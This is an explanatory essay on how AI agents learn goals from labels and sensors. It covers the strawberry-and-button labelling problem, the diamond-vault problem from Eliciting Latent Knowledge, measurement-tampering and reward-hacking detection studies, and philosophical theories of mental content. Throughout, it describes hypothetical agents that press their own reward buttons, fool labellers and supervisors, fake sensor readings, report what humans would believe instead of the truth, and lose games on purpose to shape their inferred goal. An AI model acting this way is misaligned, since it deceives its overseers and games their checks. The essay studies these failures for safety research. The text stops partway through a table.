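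Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a concept to survive a change of model. The conditions also hold approximately, so a concept can carry over reasonably well even if each observation leaves a little doubt about it. Wentworth and Lorell didn't apply the theorem to diamonds, but two separate pieces of one crystal make a plausible example. Either piece is enough to show that the material is diamond, and once we know that, we can learn little about one piece from small details of the other. A new model that predicts the same two pieces, and explains what they have in common, should then contain the information that they are diamond.

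Using pieces of crystal as the observations, instead of camera images, rules out the photograph. But the old and new models must then agree on what counts as a piece of crystal and how the pieces behave, and an agent with only a camera has to infer both. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, not how to find it in the new model.

The 2025 update of *The Plan*, a research agenda on natural abstractions, takes up that search. It proposes to study how neural networks represent patterns in their training data, and to repeat this with different networks and datasets to see whether the representations converge. Convergence would help designers recognize "diamond" in a model they had never seen. Apparent convergence would need careful checking, because the spurious features that Sutter, Yao and colleagues reported in 2026 can make a mistaken match look correct.

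Even full convergence might leave some choices to the designers. To explain heat as the motion of particles, physicists must first decide how coarsely to describe the particles, and the particles themselves don't determine that choice. Two agents with the same physics could therefore draw a concept's boundary in different places.

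## The strawberry and the vault: goals learned from labelled examples

Most goals are harder to define than diamond, so a designer might teach them by example. People label cases as instances or non-instances of the goal, and the agent looks for a concept that fits the labels. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, points out that a teacher who shows an agent a strawberry means the object that caused the webcam image, not the image itself.

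The agent also receives the label as a percept. The label has its own causes, and the agent can mistake one of them for the goal.

### From the farm to the button

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* uses the example of an agent whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal. During training, one person puts objects on the pedestal while another, the labeller, presses a button whenever she sees something that looks like a strawberry. After training, the agent can put objects there itself.

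Each "yes" label comes at the end of a causal chain. A farm grows a strawberry, someone puts it on the pedestal, the labeller sees it, she decides it is a strawberry, and she presses the button. The designers intend the label to refer to the strawberry, but it also correlates with every other step in the chain. If the agent's goal is for the labeller to believe she sees a strawberry, a convincing plastic one would satisfy it. If its goal is for something to press the button, it could build a robot to press it.

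Concepts further down the causal chain fit the labels better because they reflect earlier events as well as errors that enter along the way. Suppose the labeller slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Neither strawberries nor the labeller's beliefs can explain that label, but "something pressed the button" can. That concept also explains the labels given to strawberries, because those strawberries caused presses too.

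### Ten mistakes in a thousand labels

In an example with invented figures, the agent has 1,000 labels, 10 of which are wrong. It scores each concept by the number of bits needed to state it plus the number needed to specify the labels once the concept is known. As with AIXI's hypotheses, each extra bit halves a concept's weight.

If the agent uses "strawberry" to predict each label with 99% confidence, the labels still cost

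$$990\log_2\frac{1}{0.99} + 10\log_2\frac{1}{0.01} \approx 14.4 + 66.4 \approx 81 \text{ bits}$$

The goal "whatever gets the button pressed" explains every label, because the label is the button press. It therefore beats "strawberry" if it takes fewer than 81 extra bits to state.

An agent with a simple world model would have to describe the labeller, her eyesight and the button from scratch, which might take 5,000 bits. A better model will already contain all of these, because the agent needs them to predict its percepts. The agent then only has to pick out one variable in its model, which takes about 20 bits if the model has a million variables.

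| Concept | Bits to state it | Bits left in the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry, in either model | 20 | 81 | 101 |
| Button press, in the simple model | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Button press, in the better model | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The labels are the same in every row. With the simple model, the agent learns strawberries as its goal and would pass any test of that goal. With the better model, the button is favoured over strawberries by a factor of $2^{81}$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$. Arbital warns that this problem may first appear when the agent becomes intelligent enough to understand the labeller.

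The storeroom robot's record favoured neither reading of its goal. Labels with mistakes are worse, because they are evidence against the object being the goal. Collecting more such labels doesn't help, since 20 mistakes in 2,000 labels would give "strawberry" a penalty of about 162 bits. More careful labelling reduces the penalty, to about 11 bits for a single mistake in 1,000 labels. If there are no mistakes, the outcome depends on which concept is easier to state.

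The agent can also learn a goal based on the labeller's beliefs even when the button plays no part. If seven of the ten mistakes were plastic strawberries that she thought were real and three were slips, "what she takes for a strawberry" leaves only the three slips unexplained, which amounts to about 30 bits.

The calculation assumes that the goal concept must predict the labels by itself. A designer could instead let the agent explain the labels separately, for example by assuming that the goal is strawberries and that the labeller presses the button when she thinks she sees one, or by accident. This explains all 1,000 labels using parts the better model already has, so the strawberry goal no longer has an 81-bit penalty. Lang and Forré's method of modelling what a person believes works in a similar way. But this only puts the strawberry and the button on equal terms, and something else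 must still decide between them.

### Keeping the goal on the strawberry

One safeguard is to keep the agent's plans as close as possible to the cases people have already labelled. If every strawberry in training came from the same supermarket, the agent buys the same brand from the same shop. Nobody has to settle what the goal refers to, because a supermarket strawberry satisfies every concept in the chain. However, the agent has to judge closeness by what happens in the world. If it compares only webcam images, a good photograph of a strawberry is close to the training cases too. The safeguard also rules out new methods, which are often the reason for using a capable agent. If a disease has no cure, for example, there are no labelled cures for the agent's plan to stay close to.

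The agent might also try to find out by experiment which concept people meant, but its experiments will mislead it. If it puts a plastic strawberry on the pedestal, the labeller presses the button, which counts against "strawberry" and in favour of "what she takes for a strawberry". If it then presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty, it gets another "yes", which counts against "what she takes for a strawberry" too. The agent reads every result off the button, so its experiments will always favour "the button is pressed". A supervisor with an override button only adds another step, because the agent can fool the supervisor or press that button as well.

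Arbital suggests that the agent instead describe the possibilities to people without acting them out. A person can easily say whether a plastic strawberry that fooled the labeller would count. Like Demski's proposal to ask people about imaginary cases, this works only if people can understand the agent's descriptions.

A designer might also forbid the concept from depending on anything as far down the chain as the labeller. According to Arbital, a capable learner may get around this with a very complicated description of the object on the pedestal that amounts to a hidden model of how the labeller would react to it. The designer might keep such a model out by freezing the concept's complexity once the agent has learned it well enough. But the description "red, heart-shaped and covered in seeds" doesn't refer to the labeller, may be simpler than "strawberry", and also fits a plastic copy.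 A limit of this kind would probably work best if the training examples included fakes that people knew were fakes.

### Two kinds of reporter

Labelled answers can go wrong in the same way when people use them to train a system to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes in camera footage and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the system learns to choose plans whose videos look good to them. A plan that swaps the diamond for a perfect fake looks as good to them as one that protects it.

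To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the swap. So Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in harder ones.

This training could produce a direct translator, which converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. The predictor might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond's position and selects the description that applies.

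Training could also produce a human simulator. It takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? (direct translator) | Is the diamond there? (human simulator) |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| The system swaps it for a perfect fake | No | Yes |

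The training data can include the first two situations, but people would label the swap wrongly if they saw it. The two reporters therefore give the same answers throughout training and receive the same score. If people mislabel an example, the human simulator scores better because it makes the same mistake.

Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this last point. Under their technical conditions, if an evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, any agent that performs optimally in training gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own beliefs. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect, because the agent's best guess at the evaluator's answer may still be the truth. For an agent that must answer before it sees the label, a plastic strawberry that reliably fools the labeller is therefore more harmful than a banana peel.

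A better world model may also make training more likely to produce the human simulator. The direct translator has to convert the predictor's variables into human terms, which could become harder as the predictor grows more sophisticated. The human simulator needs a model of a person, which may stay about the same size.

### Looking for data that separates them

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to collect labels that only the direct translator would get right. In one, a person operates the vault, secretly tampers with the camera, and then supplies the label. If there were 100 software flaws to choose from, an observer who didn't think of the one the person used would be fooled, and a reporter that simulated this observer would give wrong answers in training. But a reporter that simulated a more thorough observer, who checked for all 100 flaws, would get every label right and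 still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

AI assistants could teach people more physics so that people could label harder cases. However, the predictor may learn from data faster than anyone can learn by reading, arguing and doing experiments. People could instead adopt the predictor's model of the world as their own, but that model may have no variable for "diamond". In that case, they could predict the video without being able to tell whether the diamond was there.

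This is again a problem of ontology change. The translation matters most where people don't already understand what is happening, and their labels are less reliable there. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data alone may not be enough, and that designers need a way to favour the direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* rejects a strategy if it fails in even one plausible case, because the paper's goal is a method that will still work for systems much more capable than people. It treats extra cameras as sensible, for example, but aims for safety that doesn't depend on the system being unable to fool them all. Its counterexamples therefore show that these strategies can fail, but not how often they would fail in practice.

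### Values about things nobody sees

A label can mislead even when the labeller correctly judges what she sees. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but it doesn't appear in the pictures. She ranks that world about the same as a similar one without the genocide, although she would much prefer the second if she knew about it.

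Her ranking reflects her estimate of how good each world is, but her values are about the worlds themselves. *The pointers problem distilled*, a summary of the essay, describes the likely result as an AI system that optimizes people's estimates and treats suffering they can't see as acceptable. More careful labelling wouldn't fix this, because she described her reaction to the pictures accurately.

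The system could show her the missing fact, but only if it already had reason to think the fact mattered to her. A picture also can't show some things people care about, such as whether someone else is really happy. The system would have to work out which variables in her model of the world she cares about and translate them into variables in its own model.

The problem is broader than the vault example because a person ranking pictures may never have thought of the fact that would change her mind, whereas the diamond's owner can at least say which fact she wants reported.

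### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a version of the vault built in computer code. Each example is a short program that puts a diamond in a vault and then lets a robber and a protector act on it. Three measurements check how shiny and how hard the contents are, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In a fake positive, the diamond is gone but all three checks pass. The vault might contain a rock as hard as a diamond, while altered code fools the other two checks.

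The team trained a language model to predict the three measurements from the program. They then tried to determine from the model whether the diamond was really there. They had 5,000 trusted programs, known to involve no tampering, and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which were fake positives. The training data didn't identify the fake positives.

One of their best methods used examples of failed tampering. A program that fools two of the checks but not the third produces measurements that disagree. The team trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell these cases from the trusted ones, then applied it to cases in which all three checks passed. The classifier correctly ranked a real positive against a fake one 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two other methods scored 91% and 89%.

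These results suggest that a model trained only to predict measurements can still represent the difference between a diamond and a successful trick. But on a more realistic task, recognizing incorrect functions that pass all their tests, no method improved on simple baselines. The researchers also designed the tampering themselves, and nothing in the experiment tried to evade detection. An agent that gained from tampering would have a reason to avoid the failed attempts that gave the classifier its evidence.

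A later paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, introduced models trained to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' middle layers could usually still recover the right answer.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether various methods could detect when such a model was using its faulty rule. They gave the detectors easy examples of normal behaviour, then tested them on harder questions. The best detector, which also had access to the unlabelled test questions, averaged 79% for one model and 94% for another on the same kind of score, where 50% is chance. No detector worked well on every model and task.

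The original prompts had a flaw that resembles the strawberry problem. Every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well by recognizing the name without detecting any change in the model's reasoning. When the team used 16 names of each kind, detection improved on only one of the tasks they compared, and often got much worse.

Detecting tampering from an agent's actions alone is also difficult. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a detector for agents that exploit flaws in how their work is scored. When the detector could read the agent's written reasoning, it caught 83% of cases while wrongly flagging 5% of honest runs. A version trained without the reasoning caught 23% at the same rate of false alarms.

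### Training with fewer labels, or with better-described ones

If human labels encourage a system to simulate the labeller, one response is to train it without them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a language model labels the data itself, searching for labels that are logically consistent and predict one another well. On a task where human labellers were right about 60% of the time, this method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels.

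This works only if the intended concept already stands out to the model. The researchers confirmed this by deciding to prefer poems that mentioned the sun, a preference the method had no way to discover. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) then tested what happens when something else stands out more than the truth. In one test, most methods picked up the political leaning of statements instead of their factual accuracy. Training on easy questions with known answers was not reliable either, and combining the approaches helped only partly. The concept "what people would call a strawberry" could easily stand out to a language model as much as the fruit does.

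Researchers have also built systems that resemble the vault's reporter. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, including facts that the other model has learned to conceal. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training a reporter on such a model's activity can make it less reliable about that model, by giving it blind spots for particular concepts.

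Another response is to keep the flawed labels and tell the system what is wrong with them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tried this with one-digit addition. A model had to say whether a user's answer was correct, and the reward was sometimes higher for agreeing with a wrong answer than for correcting it. Each training prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the prompt described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, a kind the model had never encountered in training.

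The model then accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training on the same rewards. When the team shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards, the model accepted wrong answers 47.6% of the time, so the improvement came from describing the evaluator correctly. But the method failed in three of the nine runs, where the model kept agreeing with the user.

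This is an experimental counterpart to explaining the strawberry labels separately from the goal. The model could attribute some of the rewards to a suggestible evaluator, so it didn't have to treat agreement as the goal in every setting. This was fairly easy in the addition task because the researchers knew the evaluator's weakness and could measure it. In the vault, the designers would have to describe an evaluator who notices tricks they can't notice themselves, and they couldn't check whether the model had interpreted the description correctly.

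## The frog and the vat: whether a signal stands for an object or for the stimulus

When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, light from the fly casts a small moving pattern on the frog's retina. Cells in the frog's visual system fire, and it darts out its tongue. The fly, the light and the pattern on the retina all caused the firing, and philosophers of mind disagree about which of them the firing represents. In the strawberry example, the button press also came at the end of a chain of causes, but the people who set up the labels could say which cause they meant. Nobody assigned a meaning to the firing of the frog's cells, so if it represents the fly, some natural fact about frogs and flies must explain why.

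The fly is a distal (far) cause of the firing, and the pattern on the retina is a proximal (near) one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls the question of how a signal can represent the far cause "the problem of distal content". The problem applies to human perception too. When you see a chair across the room, you represent a solid object some distance away, not a stream of light or a pattern of firing in your retinas. Otherwise you wouldn't try to walk over and sit on it.

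### What would count as a mistake?

The simplest theory is that a signal represents whatever reliably causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the crude causal theory. Philosophers generally reject it because it counts every link in the causal chain as part of the signal's meaning and doesn't allow a signal to be wrong. If crumpled paper blowing down the street makes you think "cat", then paper is one of the causes of that thought. On this theory, the thought was therefore about cats or paper, and you weren't wrong.

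Philosophers therefore test theories by asking which mistakes they allow. A frog will snap at almost anything small, dark and moving, including a pellet. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the signal means:

| What the signal means | A fly goes past | A black pellet rolls past | A lamp projects the pattern onto the retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food is there | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |
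| Something small, dark and moving is there | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| This pattern is on the retina | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The frog can be wrong in fewer ways when its signal stands for something closer to its nerves. If the signal stands for the pattern on the retina, only a fault in the frog's nervous system could make it false.

Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* separates two problems that the frog example combines. The first is which object the signal is about, the fly or the retina. The second is which property the signal attributes to that object, such as being food or being small and dark. A theory can solve one problem without solving the other.

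### Dretske's many routes to one object

Fred Dretske raised the problem of distal content in his 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*, using marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths instead. We could say that the bacteria have made a mistake, but we could equally say that the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Dretske concluded that nothing settles which description is right for an organism with only one way of detecting something.

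His solution requires at least two ways of detecting the object. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, either of which is enough to trigger the same internal signal. Since either one triggers it, the signal can't stand for the snake-shaped image or for the rattle. It stands for the snake, because the snake is what the two have in common.

The standard objection, which Dretske himself saw, is that the signal might mean a list of stimuli joined by "or", such as "a snake-shaped image or a rattling sound". Adding a third way of detecting snakes makes the list longer, but the list still fits the signal as well as "snake" does.

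Dretske replied that some animals can learn new routes to the same signal. If a rat learns that a certain smell goes with snakes, the smell will trigger the signal too, so no fixed list of triggers fits the signal throughout the rat's life, whereas "snake" does. Barry Loewer pointed out in 1987 that learning stops when the animal dies, so the list is then complete. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* adds that Dretske might count routes the animal could have learned but never did, though Loewer was unsure that this would work.

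Garson answers by appealing to biological function. Two rats with different experiences will have different lists of stimuli, but they inherit the same mechanism, whose function is to respond to whatever stimuli learning recruits, not to either rat's list. This deals with Loewer's point, but an opponent could say that the signal then means "one of the stimuli that learning has recruited", which is still about stimuli and isn't a fixed list. Garson would then need to explain why learning recruited those stimuli and not others. Presumably it recruited them because they went with snakes, so the snake explains more than the open-ended list does.

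Peter Schulte gives a different reply, which appeals to perceptual constancy. As a tennis ball moves away from you, its image on your retina shrinks, but the ball seems to stay the same size. Many different images lead to one signal for its size. Schulte proposes that the signal represents its most natural cause, meaning the one that needs the fewest "or"s to describe. In this case, that is the ball's actual size. Garson finds this rule ad hoc because it gives the right answer without a deeper reason. That seems a little harsh, since scientists also prefer one common cause to a long list of separate ones. But scientists use this preference to decide what to believe, and Schulte would need a further argument to show that it also determines what a signal means.

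Another problem with Dretske's appeal to learning is that it suggests an animal born with a fixed detector, as the frog may be, can't represent anything definite. He later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, which leaves open what innate signals represent.

### Fodor's one-way dependence

Fodor's own theory, from 1987, compares the links between a thought and its causes. A fox in poor light may make you think "dog", but only because dogs cause that thought and the fox looks like a dog. If dogs stopped causing the thought, foxes would stop too. But if you learned to recognize foxes, they would stop causing it while dogs continued to. So the fox link depends on the dog link, but not the other way round.

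As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out the theory, a mental symbol means dog if:

1. it is a law that dogs cause the symbol;
2. anything else that causes the symbol does so only because dogs do, while dogs would cause it regardless;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

The third condition excludes cases like that of Pavlov's dogs. A dog may salivate at a bell because it used to salivate at food, but its saliva doesn't mean food.

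The theory explains why the thought "dog" doesn't mean foxes, but it has trouble explaining why the thought doesn't mean a retinal image. Suppose, unrealistically, that dogs cause the thought through just one retinal image. If that image stopped causing the thought, dogs would stop causing it too. But if dogs changed their appearance, they would stop causing the thought, while the old image would still cause it. Dogs' ability to cause the thought therefore depends on the image's ability to cause it, but not the reverse, so the theory implies that the thought means the image.

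Dogs cause the thought of a dog through many images, sounds and smells. If one image stopped causing the thought, dogs could still cause it through the others. And if dogs changed how they look, sound and smell, each of the old stimuli could still cause the thought on its own. No single causal link supports all the others, so the theory gives the thought no meaning. Fodor gave two reasons why his theory doesn't make thoughts mean stimuli at the sense organs, and Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenge both in *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*.

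Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that newer theories based on information also place a signal's meaning at the wrong point in the causal chain from object to signal.

### What the frog's signal is for

Another family of theories starts from biological function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured them because they pumped. Pumping is therefore their function, and a heart that doesn't pump is defective even if it thumps. If signals have functions too, a signal can be wrong in the same sense that a heart can be defective.

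Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal, which in the frog is the machinery that aims and fires the tongue. Evolution preserved this machinery because it fed frogs, and it could feed them only when there was food where they snapped. So the signal means that food is there, rather than that a certain pattern is on the retina, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is making a mistake.

But every time a frog caught a fly, light had also reached its eye and formed an image. A similar worry arises for oxygen and gravity, which the frog needed too. Millikan's interpreters answer that only conditions specific to the signal count, which rules out oxygen because it is present whether or not the signal fires. That answer doesn't obviously rule out the retinal image, which comes and goes with the signal.

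Karen Neander holds that a signal represents whatever natural selection favoured the visual system for responding to. The frog's visual system responds both to flies and to patterns on the retina, but it responds to the patterns as a means of responding to the flies, not the other way round. On her view, the signal therefore represents the fly rather than the pattern on the retina.

Neander, however, thinks the frog's signal means something like "small, dark and moving" rather than "food". A frog's eye can't detect nutrients, and evolution can't favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. On her account, a frog that snaps at a pellet isn't mistaken.

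Schulte objects that Neander's rule can make a signal stand for something too remote from what the animal perceives. He imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to snap at red insects because toads need potassium. These toads respond to the potassium by responding to the colour, so the rule seems to make their signal about potassium, which they cannot see, whereas Neander wanted it to be about the insect's visible features.

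Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu challenges Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are no snorf about, a consequence she accepts. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would walk up to it. This behaviour fits Neander's theory, on which the state means red.

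Both theories make meaning depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of himself that forms by accident. Swampman would talk and act like Davidson, but he has no evolutionary past, so his brain states have no functions and, on these theories, are about nothing. Many people find this hard to believe. Defenders reply that a theory of what meaning is in real creatures doesn't have to fit our intuitions about imaginary ones.

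### Mill and the permanent possibility of sensation

Phenomenalists denied that there is anything beyond actual and possible sensations for a signal to be about, whereas everyone discussed so far has assumed that there is a fly and asked how a signal could be about it. Skorupski (2006), in *Mill, phenomenalism, and the self*, traces the view to George Berkeley, but its best-known version is in John Stuart Mill's *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865).

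Mill sees a piece of white paper on a table, goes into another room, and still believes the paper exists. He takes this to mean that he would have the same sensations again if he went back. He calls matter a "permanent possibility of sensation". These possibilities come in groups, and one group regularly follows another. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and matter*, Mill thought that we come to attach our ideas of causation to these groups and not to the sensations themselves. On this view, if a log burns away while nobody is watching, one group of possibilities ends.

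This provides the best defence of the percept reading. Everything anyone has learned about diamonds came through the senses, and every further test of whether something is a diamond will end in another sensation. If two hypotheses agree about every sensation we would have, whatever we did, no test could favour either, and it is hard to say how they would differ. It then seems unnecessary to suppose that a diamond is anything more than all its possible appearances, and a goal about sensations would be a more accurate statement of the old goal.

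Even if this is right, a photograph of a diamond is still not a diamond. For Mill, a diamond is the whole group of possibilities, including how it would look from behind, how heavy it would feel and what it would scratch. A photograph over a robot's camera provides only one view, and a robot that reached out would touch paper. To provide the whole group, a delusion box would have to give the right response to every possible action, including any attempt to leave the box.

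Most philosophers have given up phenomenalism. Pelczar's *Phenomenalism* (2022) defends it, but the book's abstract mentions its "current unpopularity". In an influential objection, Roderick Chisholm argued that a statement about an object doesn't by itself imply anything about sensations. The New World Encyclopedia illustrates this with wallpaper. White wallpaper looks white in white light, but in red light it looks red, just as red wallpaper does in white light. To get from "the wallpaper is white" to a sensation, we have to add that the light is white and that our eyes are working. Those are also statements about physical things, so a phenomenalist has to translate them into statements about sensations too, and each translation will need further conditions of the same sort.

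The view also leaves a good deal unexplained. The log warms the room and turns to ash while nobody is watching. If the log and the room are only possibilities during that time, one mere possibility seems to be heating another. The explanation is much simpler if a real log was burning the whole time.

The wallpaper objection undermines the claim that a goal about sensations is a plainer statement of the agent's old goal, but it doesn't rule out an agent valuing its sensations.

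### Putnam's brain in a vat

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam describes a case where something close to the percept reading would be correct. A brain has spent its whole existence in a vat, connected to a computer that gives it the experiences of an ordinary life. The machinery has always existed, so no engineer who knew about trees built it. The brain has experiences that seem to be of trees and uses a word that sounds like our "tree".

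Putnam argues that when a brain in a vat uses the word "tree", the word doesn't refer to trees, because the brain has never had any contact with them, even indirectly. Resemblance isn't enough for reference. If an ant crawling across the sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill, it hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has never had any contact with him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* lists Putnam's three suggestions for what the word refers to instead:

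- trees in the image, which means the succession of experiences that the brain has;
- the electrical impulses that cause those experiences;
- the features of the computer program that cause the impulses.

If the brain's word "tree" referred to actual trees, "Here is a tree" would be false, because there is no tree near the vat. On any of Putnam's suggestions for what the word refers to, the sentence can be true. He uses this to argue that "I am a brain in a vat" is false whoever thinks it. An ordinary person isn't in a vat, so the thought is false for them. It is also false for a lifelong brain in a vat, because its word "vat" would refer to vats in the image or to part of the program, and it isn't in either.

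The first two suggestions are percept readings. The third differs slightly because the program is outside the brain, though inside the device that produces the brain's percepts. Dretske's argument would favour the third, because the impulses keep changing as the brain seems to walk around a tree, but they all depend on the same record in the program.

That record also preserves the difference between a diamond and a photograph of one. Suppose the program simulates a storeroom with diamonds in it, and the brain wants there to be diamonds. If "diamond" refers to the program's records of diamonds, taping a simulated photograph over a simulated camera won't give the brain what it wants, because the program will then contain a record of a photograph but no more records of diamonds than before. So even for a brain that has spent its whole life in the vat, the photograph is as good as a diamond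 only on the first two suggestions.

If someone was kidnapped and put in a vat only last night, however, her word "tree" still refers to trees, because it got its meaning from years of contact with them. She is therefore wrong when she says "Here is a tree". A robot that learned about diamonds in a real storeroom and then switched on a delusion box is in the same position, except that it knows it switched on the box. Putnam's argument gives it no grounds for saying that the box contains diamonds.

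Her words might eventually change their meaning. In 1988, Tyler Burge discussed cases of "slow switching", in which someone unknowingly moves to a planet with a different liquid in place of water and, after long enough, comes to have thoughts about the new liquid. If that is right, a robot that stayed in the box for years might come to use "diamond" to refer to something in the box's program. But when it decided whether to enter, "diamond" still meant the stones, and by that standard the box was a bad choice.

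### Binding "diamond" to a diamond sensor

Suppose a robot has a sensor that lights up for diamonds, and its improved world model now represents the stone and the light separately. These theories differ on what its old "diamond" signal stood for.

| Theory | What "diamond" stood for |
|---|---|
| Dretske | Unsettled with one fixed sensor; the stone if the robot has several and can learn to use new ones |
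| Fodor | The light with one sensor; nothing definite with several |
| Millikan | Whatever had to be present for past uses of the signal to succeed |
| Neander | Something outside with the features that the sensor responds to |
| Mill | All the readings that a diamond would give under every possible test |
| Putnam | The stone if the robot learned among stones; possibly a feature of the program if it spent its whole existence in a simulation |

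Only Fodor's theory clearly favours the sensor, and it does so because of a flaw that its critics regard as a reason to reject it. All the theories except Mill's also make meaning depend on causes or history, not just on a variable's role in predicting percepts, so they count against the first premise of the argument for letting the goal move.

Dretske's theory has the most practical implication for a designer, which is to give the agent several kinds of sensor and keep adding new ones. This also helps with the world model. In the variation on Hibbard's example, an agent with one sensor got a shorter model by leaving the object out. But if a camera, a scale and a scratch test all agree, a single stone explains why, and a model that includes the stone may well be shorter. If a delusion box faked all three, the robot's signal would be wrong on Dretske's theory but right on the percept reading.

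On Neander's theory, the robot's signal is about something outside the robot, but it may not be about diamonds. If the sensor responds to sparkle and shape, a good glass copy satisfies the signal as well as a diamond does. A designer who wants diamonds needs a sensor that responds to a property glass lacks, such as a diamond's hardness.

On Millikan's theory, what the robot's signal means depends on how its design was selected. If its makers kept the designs that filled the storeroom with stones, the stones explain its success and the signal means stones. But if an automatic process kept whichever designs produced the most "diamond" readings, the readings explain its success. The signal could then stand for the camera reading, even though the theory is meant to tie signals to the world. The same argument doesn't apply to the frog, because an image on its retina never fed it.

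The philosophers also can't appeal to what somebody intended, as the robot's makers can, because they want to explain how anything comes to have a meaning in the first place. Fodor used this restriction against the idea that training fixes meaning. A pupil who has learned "dog" might have applied the word to a fox on the last day of training, so we can't rule out that the pupil learned "dog or fox" without appealing to what the teacher had in mind. Designers can say that the word "diamond" in their specification means the stone, just as people decided that a red octagon means "stop".

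That settles what their word means, but not what the signal inside the robot stands for or what the robot will pursue. Natural selection favoured the kimu because they avoided the snorf, but they still walk up to a red flag. Similarly, a robot whose goal is tied to the sensor's light will pursue the light, even if "diamond" used to mean the stone on every theory.

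## The chess player: steering the evidence toward an easier goal

A robot that pursues its sensor's reading has a reason to fake the reading. A designer might try to remove that reason by having the agent treat the reading as evidence about its goal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* develops this idea with an agent that doesn't know its true utility function and learns about it from its rewards. But an agent that controls its sensor also controls this evidence, so it may steer the evidence toward an easier goal.

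### Reward as evidence

The paper's running example is an agent that is supposed to win at chess. A referee looks at the state of the world, $s$, and scores it with the true utility function $u^*$. This score, $\check r = u^*(s)$, is the inner reward. It reaches the agent through a sensor that may alter it, so the agent receives the observed reward

$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

The delusion function $d_s$ serves the same purpose as Ring and Orseau's box. A working sensor passes the score on unchanged, while a reprogrammed one might output 1 whatever the referee decides. The state $s$ consists of the sensor's condition and the inner state $\check s$, which includes everything else, such as the position on the board.

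The agent takes one action and receives one reward. It has two sets of beliefs:

- $B$ predicts what will happen. $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the sensor then reads $r$.
- $C$ concerns the goal. $C(u)$ is the prior probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the total probability of the utility functions that give $s$ a score of $r$.

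Everitt and Hutter assume that $B$ and $C$ agree about the reward whenever the sensor reports the true reward. The two can differ when the agent tampers with the sensor. If the agent has forced the sensor to read 1, $B$ predicts a 1 with certainty, but $C(1 \mid s)$ is still only the probability that the state's true reward is 1.

When the agent sees a reward, it discards every utility function that would have given the state a different score. It then values the state by the utility functions that remain:

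$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r)$$

The agent therefore judges a plan by the goal it will believe in afterwards, and its plan can affect what that goal will be.

### Losing on purpose

In the worked example, the game can end up in a neutral position or in a loss, and the agent can choose which. It can also choose how its sensor behaves. It considers two utility functions:

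| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
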